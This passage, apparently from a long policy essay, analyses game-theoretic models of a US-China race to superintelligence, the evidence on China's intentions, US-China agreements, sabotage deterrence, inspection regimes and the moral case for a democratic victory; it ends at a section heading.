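Their argument about danger doesn't change what a state should do, because only the order of the payoffs matters. Danger lowers the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, which is still better than the 0 for holding back alone. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, so both states still race, but they get a worse result. Danger would change a state's choice if it made a mutual race worse than holding back alone, or racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

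If a racer doubts that winning would bring dominance over its rivals, racing alone is worth no more to it than mutual restraint. Racing is then weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better.

Racing stops being weakly dominant only in the paper's last table, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A state then does better to hold back if its rival will, which makes the game a trust dilemma. This works, but the increase to 5 needs more support. The benefits it is meant to reflect include joint safety research, common rules for testing and a lower risk of war. States have to cooperate to get these, not just refrain from racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to estimate how likely that cooperation is.

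They could have reached the same result without assuming a treaty, using their own argument about danger. They apply that argument only to a mutual race, but a state that races alone also cuts corners and can lose control of its AI. It may be more careful than a state with a rival, so the reduction in its payoff should be smaller. But any reduction from 3 would make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, and racing would no longer be even weakly dominant.

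Holding back against a rival that races is not prudent in any of the tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. Even if extinction is much worse than domination, that is a reason to hold back alone only if doing so makes extinction less likely, and the formal models differ on whether it does.

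### A threshold for pausing

These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams in their model choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. The teams may take greater risks if they know more about each other's progress or if there are more teams. In the model, a team can't lose more from a disaster than it would gain by winning.

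*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, because Dung is one of its seven authors. Two others work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states lose C. A winner that paused always keeps control, but one that raced keeps it only with probability s. They set s at 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe when the winner raced.

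P is a state's chance of winning if both states race or both pause, so it is 0.5 when they are evenly matched. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ is technological uncertainty. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

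C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Suppose two states are level, W = 1, and the difference between winning and losing counts as 1. A catastrophe must then be about 1.59 worse than losing before a state should join its rival in a pause, and about 8.86 worse before it should pause alone. If the loser shares some of the benefits, so that W is 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91.

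One can see how danger changes the game by working out the payoffs for three values of C, with the two states level and W = 1:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is dominant |

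When C is 2, the payoffs are in the same order as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last table. Here danger by itself produces the trust dilemma, because it makes racing alone less attractive.

Between the two thresholds, the right choice depends on how much a state trusts its rival. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause. When C is 3, it needs about 48% confidence, and when C is 5, only 20%. So even danger too small to justify pausing alone can greatly reduce the trust that a joint pause requires.

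The value of C should match the disasters that the 15% risk covers. That figure comes from surveys about a wider range of disasters than extinction, including permanent loss of human control and the collapse of institutions. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates for extinction are around 5%. Many people would say that extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing a race, since the citizens of a defeated country could still have children and decent lives, but combining the harm of extinction with the 15% risk would overstate the danger. At the other extreme, a government that regards domination as no better than extinction has a C of 0 when W is 1, and it will race.

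Roussel and colleagues think that governments' perception of C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this is evidence that people think a catastrophe is possible, not of how bad they think it would be. It is also weak evidence about the governments now in office. When Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September 2026, he spoke of the consequences of losing to China.

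### Can a state that pauses still win?

The model favours pausing in one important respect, in that a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and any such win is safe. A state that stopped work altogether could not win, so "pausing" here means something like slow and careful development.

Pausing alone can be rational only under the assumption that a pausing state might still win. If a state that is level with its rival pauses while the rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, because the more careful state might still win. That gain in safety is worth the loss if C is above 8.86. But if a pausing state had no chance of winning, the racing rival would certainly win and the risk would stay at 15%, so no value of C could justify pausing alone.

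The treatment of mutual pauses may bias the result in the opposite direction. One of the two states still ends up with superintelligence, so when W is 1 a joint pause gives each state an even chance of victory or complete defeat. Many governments would prefer a real moratorium, which would leave neither state dominated, though neither would have the benefits of safe superintelligence.

The model also gives a way to test Aschenbrenner's idea about leads. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader should pause regardless of what its rival does. In that sense, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead lets a state be cautious. The laggard, however, should race, because it has a 38% chance of overtaking a leader that pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

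In the model, the overall risk of catastrophe in this case is about 6%, compared with 15% when two evenly matched states race and zero when both pause. A lead can therefore reduce the danger if the leader uses it to be more cautious, but some danger remains while the laggard still sees a chance to win.

A larger σ makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for level states with W = 1 drop to about 0.76 and 2.16. σ is better interpreted as how much luck decides the race than as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues interpret it, because someone always wins in their equations. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less.

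### When danger makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a player who holds back prevents nothing, and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI. Its value is V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys second receives a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

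Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. The player should deploy first as soon as V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D. But the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

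Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 1,000 if it goes wrong. The player who deploys it loses 10 in doing so, and the loser of the race gains nothing. Each player will want to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 262.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader can expect to lose 130 but deploys anyway, because the follower can expect to lose 200. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 2,000 doesn't delay the race, but it widens the range of AGI values at which both players expect to lose.

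Racing is each player's best choice, given what it expects of the other. Each would prefer that nobody deployed, but neither can choose that outcome, because the rival is about to deploy. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer as research continues, but the calculation compares leading and following at a single moment, so a player who holds back gains no extra time for research. If the rival would also wait another year, the size of D would matter again. In the example, a year that raised the chance of safety from 80% to 90% would cut each player's expected loss by 100.

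Tan contrasts this result with a model from the RAND Corporation, in which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since they model the decision to enter a race and he models a race already under way. If he is right, the results are compatible, because danger is a good reason for two states to avoid starting a race but has less influence as one of them nears the finish.

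Danger can even speed up the race if a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then grows by D multiplied by the difference in safety. With D at 1,000 and a difference of five percentage points, the player gains another 50 by leading, and this gain increases with the severity of the catastrophe. By the same calculation, a player who thinks its rival is safer should let the rival go first, but few racers are likely to think that.

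Tan also predicts that limited accidents will not slow the race, since they mainly make people revise their estimates of D. OpenAI's pauses after the July attack do not fit this prediction well, but they are a poor test of it, because an accident can also make the responsible company lose customers and face investigations. Its rivals do not share these losses, so they don't cancel out. Tan would therefore require developers to post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To correct the incentive completely, the liability would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay. The alternative is to share the prize, and in the example above the loser would have to receive about 49% of it.

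### What if rivals can see each other stop?

Tan's players each make a single decision about deployment. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped. A disaster would destroy all future profits, but firms that stop in time keep earning money from the technology they already have.

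At first, a little more technology raises a firm's profits by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of losing them, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later the danger outweighs the extra profit, and each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. The heads of two AI companies have described their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that too, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

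If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where the danger becomes too great. At that point, a firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival would then want to stop too. Competition still makes them go further than a monopolist would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop when the rate of disaster reached about 0.43 per period, while two equally advanced firms could continue until it reached 0.8.

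This arrangement can fail if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, it keeps gaining on the firm that stopped, and the danger continues. In another example, two firms may race until disaster strikes if noticing takes more than 15 periods on average.

Distrust can also lead firms to race to ruin. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race to ruin. If it is intermediate, they may either stop or race to ruin, and if it is high, two rational firms will probably stop. In the example, with an average delay of two periods, trust is low when the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9%, and high when it is above about 17%. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology. With less danger, the firms would need more trust to stop.

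Faster detection does not always help. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also reduces the loss from racing until the rival has stopped. At some intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore cause a joint pause to break down, and only much better monitoring restores it.

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances at a constant speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low, but keep pace with safety research if it is high, without any government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other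 to do.

Racing has to be considerably dangerous before the firms are better off slowing down. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research would then cut their profit growth to 10% a year. If the danger is constant once they get ahead of safety research, they are better off pacing together only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 10% a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to break away, which is stronger the longer it can hide new capabilities, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

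These firms care only about their profits, so they treat a threat to everyone's lives as only a threat to their business. Owners who also cared about their own survival, or anyone else's, would slow down at a lower level of danger. A government that cares about its citizens' lives as well as the state's power should do the same.

### Which model fits the United States and China?

The models differ mainly in what a player can achieve by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back achieves nothing, because the rival deploys at once and at the same risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful state may still win and so prevent a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can lead its rivals to stop by stopping first, at least if news travels fast and the rivals are rational.

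In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, while in the other two economists' models firms that fall behind still earn profits. Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore weaken Tan's result in particular. If losing the race would leave a country poorer and less influential but still independent, it has less reason to deploy an unsafe system to avoid coming second.

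All of these models leave out the possibility that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, which makes winning less valuable. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the race ends when one state builds superintelligence. If the loser did continue, the winner would face the danger of its own system first and of the rival's later, unless it was able and willing to use its lead to stop the rival.

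If the US government knew that China would deploy AGI next month whatever the United States did, it would be close to the position of Tan's player. Even then, it should hesitate if its own system were more dangerous than China's, or if a month's work could make its system much safer. If China were years away from AGI, or would slow down if the United States did, the United States could reduce its own risk by holding back.

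## Is the rival racing, and would restraint change that?

How much a country gains by holding back depends on what its rival is doing and how the rival would respond. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if either country or both race, and negligible if both hold back. If China would race whatever the United States did, American restraint would leave the risk at 10%. If China would certainly race if the United States did, but had only a 30% chance of racing if the United States held back, American restraint would cut the risk to 3%.

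Holding back could also tempt China to race by giving it a better chance of winning. On these figures, that couldn't raise the danger of catastrophe above 10%, but it would make Chinese dominance more likely, the outcome American defenders of racing fear most.

The moral case depends on the same facts. Someone who says that America must race to protect the world from a Chinese superintelligence assumes that China would otherwise build one. If China would race only because America does, American racing creates the danger to the world that it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to treat a rival as certain to race, and they add that a state can influence what its rival does. In 2025 they did not believe that an AGI race had begun.

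### What is China doing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concluded in 2026 that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that the two countries have not yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This public evidence is inconclusive, because Americans could have spread the story and still be right, and a secret Chinese programme would leave few public traces. Private investment figures are also inconclusive. American companies attract more, but the figures leave out what the Chinese state spends.

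Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which is weak evidence against a race, since a state that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would presumably keep its best AI to itself. Open source was a main theme of the World Internet Conference in November 2026, which China's internet regulator co-hosts. Developers defend the practice partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But a company that is behind loses little by publishing and can win users from more expensive American rivals. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese companies kept releasing weights after taking the lead.

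The evidence on the other side includes an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in state media on 13 September. He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also warned of threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure and the military. The article is good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because a minister who wanted only a general lead in technology could have written the same thing.

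In July, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years working on self-improving AI systems, which might turn a small lead into a decisive one. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. That promise may not be kept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept its commitment to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Tang's plan suggests that at least one Chinese company may be racing, as some American companies may be, but it does not show that the Chinese government is.

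Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that they were months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed distant. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worry Americans. According to a Bloomberg column carried by Mint, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, but acknowledged a need for balance.

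Xu was describing a country that wants to catch up. People who think the danger is distant have little reason to slow down, but they probably don't assume that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Their views could change quickly. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a model from Moonshot AI came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of hacking skills, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cybersecurity data. The Bloomberg column also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

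Chinese regulators warned in the 2025 edition of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition they added that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend". Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, opposes letting such fears hold back AI development. But he would restrict systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which relays a report from the South China Morning Post. If the government enforced such restrictions, they could apply to the systems Z.AI wants to build.

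China is trying hard to catch up, but there is little public evidence that its government's main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI first. Even so, a country that has nearly caught up can start racing later.

On 23 November, the New York Times published an opinion article predicting that Chinese leaders would become alarmed and clamp down on their own AI companies, so Americans who fear losing their lead should be patient. If the prediction is right, restraint would disadvantage America much less than defenders of racing suppose. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared the article to fiction and praised the "fast, steady pace" of Chinese AI. The reply is weak evidence against the prediction, since a state newspaper would probably have denied it even if it were true.

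### Could fear start a race?

In a trust dilemma, each side's fear can increase the other's. American officials cite Chinese progress as a reason to go faster and to deny China advanced chips. Chinese officials see the chip controls as an attempt to keep their country weak, so they press companies to catch up, and American officials then cite that effort as proof that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

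Chinese planners have good reason to worry that the United States is racing. They can read the recommendation to Congress for a new Manhattan Project and the US president's claim that whoever wins AI wins. American policy may be too inconsistent to count as racing, but a cautious planner would not rely on that.

The release of Anthropic's Mythos shows how one country's progress can spur the other's. Mythos can find security flaws automatically, and the Journal reports that Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had matched Mythos. But Chinese officials were alarmed that an American company had a powerful hacking tool, and they might have reacted the same way if the company had developed it slowly and carefully. If so, milder language from Washington would not reassure China much while American AI kept advancing.

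China also has its own reasons to want powerful AI. President Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether the country can compete globally, so Chinese companies would keep working on it even if the United States stopped. But they could pursue growth and better products without taking the risk of building superintelligence. Fear of American dominance is one of the few things that could make that risk seem worthwhile, and American restraint could reduce that fear.

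Beijing's reaction to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is weak evidence that China would reject equal limits. On 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called such appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for hobbling a rival. But Amodei had also asked the United States to keep its chip controls and take other measures to slow China, so the spokesman was dismissing a proposal that would have kept China behind. Even equal limits might preserve the American lead, so China would probably ask for something in return for accepting them.

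### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. On 19 May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China named their dialogue and agreed to hold the next exchange by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" of superintelligence and set up a communication channel for incidents.

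Trump gave two different accounts of the Chinese position. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Later he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. If the second account is accurate, China asked for American restraint. But a country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask the country ahead to stop, so the request would be poor evidence of how China would behave if it were ahead.

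The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

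Such an understanding could make an accidental war less likely if both armed forces followed it. It would not limit how fast either country develops AI, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi had said similar things about human control at a conference in July and at the White House in September. These statements committed him to little, since a government can race to superintelligence while sincerely hoping to control it.

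The incident channel is also a modest achievement, because a hotline is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, and even then the other side may not answer. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on a crisis line.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip policy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Earlier sales of Nvidia's H200 chips had suggested that the United States was not consistently trying to slow China down. The new rules weaken that evidence, and Chinese officials are likely to give them more weight than the friendly statements made in Shenzhen.

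### Threatening sabotage

States might be able to deter a race without trusting each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that each threaten to sabotage any project by which a rival seeks to dominate the others with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if they failed, might bomb the data centres. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project gains little by racing, and it can hold back knowing that it could stop a rival that raced.

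Sabotage could lead to war. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage, however, works only if a state acts before its rival succeeds, and the evidence for acting may be secret and ambiguous. From outside, an intelligence explosion might look like normal activity at a busy data centre. A government could therefore attack a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

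It is also unclear whether the threat would be credible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would be even less willing. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a conflict over AI could easily become entangled with one over the island.

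Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states are already vulnerable to sabotage, whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. If so, governments would be safer if they discussed in advance which projects they would regard as a threat and how they would respond. They could also begin with measures that kill nobody, such as corrupting a training run. This vulnerability is a good reason to talk about sabotage, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage safe to rely on. If states hid or buried their data centres, each would know less about what the other was doing and have more reason to fear the worst.

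Sabotage is probably more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. With an agreement, inspectors could give a government better evidence before it acted, and its rival would know in advance which activities were forbidden.

### Agreements that inspectors can check

Inspectors could check compliance with an agreement on frontier AI because the largest training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. Developers use tens of thousands of advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories, and the biggest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Governments could register chips as they leave the factory and declare where the chips are installed. Inspectors could then count the chips and examine records of their use to check that nobody had combined them for a forbidden training run. Satellite images and power consumption could reveal undeclared sites, and protection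 for whistleblowers would make a secret project harder to staff.

How much inspections help depends on how many violations they catch. Suppose the American government is 60% confident that China will comply, and inspectors would catch a violation 80% of the time without raising false alarms. After a clean inspection, its confidence should rise to about 88%. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, it would rise to 75%. In one example based on the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state should join a pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. Only the inspections that catch 80% of violations would meet that threshold.

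The most serious long-term problem is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If a dangerous training run required 100,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would require about 100 after ten years. Rendall and colleagues expect people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. By then, an agreement between two governments would not be enough. A 2020 survey had already found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns.

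A moratorium that lasted only ten years would still give researchers and diplomats time to prepare. It might last longer, because researchers need many chips to test new algorithms, so limits on computing power could also slow algorithmic progress. If the number of chips required for a training run halved only every two years, a run that needs 100,000 today would need about 3,000 after ten years, and inspectors might still be able to find them.

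Governments would also have to accept the inspections. AI is harder to count than missiles, and foreign inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Inspectors could reduce that risk by checking how much computing power a company used without seeing its models, but they would learn less about what the company was doing. Proposals for an international agency or a joint monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy.

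In return, the United States could offer to lift its chip controls, as China wants. An American hawk would object that more chips would help China race, and they would help if the agreement collapsed. But chips that a seller has registered in an inspected data centre are easier to monitor than chips that a buyer has smuggled in. Chips that a Chinese company rents in someone else's data centre are easier still to monitor, and the owner can cut off the company's access. The November rules on remote access may therefore slow Chinese companies but also push some of their work to places where Americans cannot monitor it.

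### Sharing safety research

Governments could cooperate on safety without limiting AI. Rendall and colleagues think joint research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. Joint research would make the first developer to deploy a superintelligence, in whichever country, more likely to know how to align it.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) makes the narrower proposal that the two countries help each other contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and global supply chains. The United States could do this without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down.

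Even this much cooperation has drawbacks. Zhang and Du point out that a laboratory that reports a failure makes others safer but bears the burden itself, and may show attackers a weakness. Safety research can also make AI more useful, since a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product and a better weapon. The two countries could begin by sharing test methods and reports of flaws that developers have already fixed, which would be less useful to a competitor.

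Less obviously, safer AI can make racing more attractive. In the example of evenly matched states from the model by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe is twice as bad as losing, with both measured against winning. When racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would. If joint research cut that risk to 5%, each would do better to race whatever the other did. A pause that might have avoided the danger altogether would then break down, leaving a 5% risk.

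If the two states would have raced anyway, however, the same research would cut the risk from 15% to 5%. Since neither government has agreed to any limit on AI development, this currently seems the more relevant comparison. The two governments should share the research, but preferably while they also negotiate limits, so that each improvement in safety does not become a reason to go faster.

### When would restraint be foolish?

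To think restraint foolish, an American government would have to believe that China would race to superintelligence even if it could see the United States holding back. It would also have to believe that China was close enough to win during the delay, that Americans would not notice in time to catch up, and that no combination of inspections, threats and access to chips would change China's mind.

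A government that is 80% sure of each of these four claims, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. The correct figure would be higher because the claims are not independent, since a determined rival is also more likely to hide its work and refuse inspections. Still, it is easy to be too confident in a conclusion that requires four claims about a secretive government. Even if all four were true, they would not rule out a short delay for safety.

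The government could learn more about China's intentions by proposing that both countries accept the same limits on their largest training runs, with inspections, in exchange for looser chip controls. The offer would bind the United States only if China agreed. China might use the negotiations to gain time, but American companies could keep working during the talks. A refusal would be better evidence of China's intentions than the dismissal of a plan designed to keep China behind. It still would not prove that China was racing, since China might distrust the inspectors.

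## Would the world be better off if a democracy won?

If China refused equal limits and raced to superintelligence, it might be prudent for the United States to race too. It might still be wrong, because a race endangers people everywhere, most of whom gain nothing from American power. The usual moral defence appeals to what those people would suffer if a dictatorship won. It has four premises:

1. Someone will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AGI.
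2. A democracy would use that advantage much better than an autocracy would.
3. Racing makes it more likely that a democracy will win.
4. The benefit of a likelier democratic victory outweighs the danger that racing adds.

Only the moral case for racing needs the premise that the world would be better off if a democracy won, since a dictator has as much prudential reason as a president to fear a rival's superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose to attack the prudential case partly because it assumes less.

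Amodei's company, Anthropic, has made both appeals. Testifying to the Senate on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". The following May, Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* opened with a broader claim: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." A Kenyan has no reason to put American security first, but she might agree that democracies should lead.

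### The fear of permanent tyranny

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk of AI". He wrote that China's rulers see AI as a way to control their population and intend to spread it through the phone networks they supply, the countries they lend to and apps such as TikTok. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) summary, Andreessen wanted the West to seek technological superiority instead of giving in to panic about AI.

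Exports of surveillance technology can do great harm, but buying a Chinese phone network does not put a country under Chinese rule. The moral case needs a reason to think AI would make tyranny much worse or much harder to escape than it is now.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects AI to improve health almost wherever people use it, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He thinks it will probably also improve propaganda and surveillance, which dictators rely on, and he writes that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate." He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside autocracies.

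Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that AI could remove that limit on their power. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A surveillance system could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so. AI companions could get to know people over years and gradually shape their opinions. AI could also advise the ruler on how to combine these tools.

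In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also discusses robotic police and nearly perfect lie detectors. He argues that if the army and police were machines programmed to obey one person, that person would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Such a dictatorship might never end, unlike all previous ones.

Permanence greatly increases the harm. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year will last 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1%, it would last 1,000 years on average, and about forty generations would live under it instead of two. How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born. Someone who cares only about people alive today should still fear the dictatorship, but it would matter little to her whether it lasted for centuries.

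There is also reason to fear a permanent dictatorship even if the dictator isn't unusually cruel. Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". People discover moral mistakes by arguing and trying different ways of living, and a permanent regime would stop them. If a government had made its rule permanent in 1800, slavery might still be legal. That includes the American government, so there is the same reason to fear permanent dominance by a democracy.

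Nobody knows whether such a regime is possible. It would have to survive its founder's death and quarrels over who controlled the AI, and it would need AI that reliably obeyed. If nobody can build such AI, the main danger from a Chinese superintelligence is loss of control, and losing control of an American one would be no less dangerous.

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and says it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He bases his fear on its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, argues that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. The essay points out that Amodei himself says the Chinese people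 are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression.

This is a better objection to the prudential case than to the moral one. Impartial morality counts the suffering of 1.4 billion Chinese people as much as anyone else's. But an American victory alone would not free them. Their government could keep using less advanced AI to repress them, which Amodei thinks may be the default outcome in China. To help them, the winner would have to interfere in how China is governed.

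### What would a democracy do with its victory?

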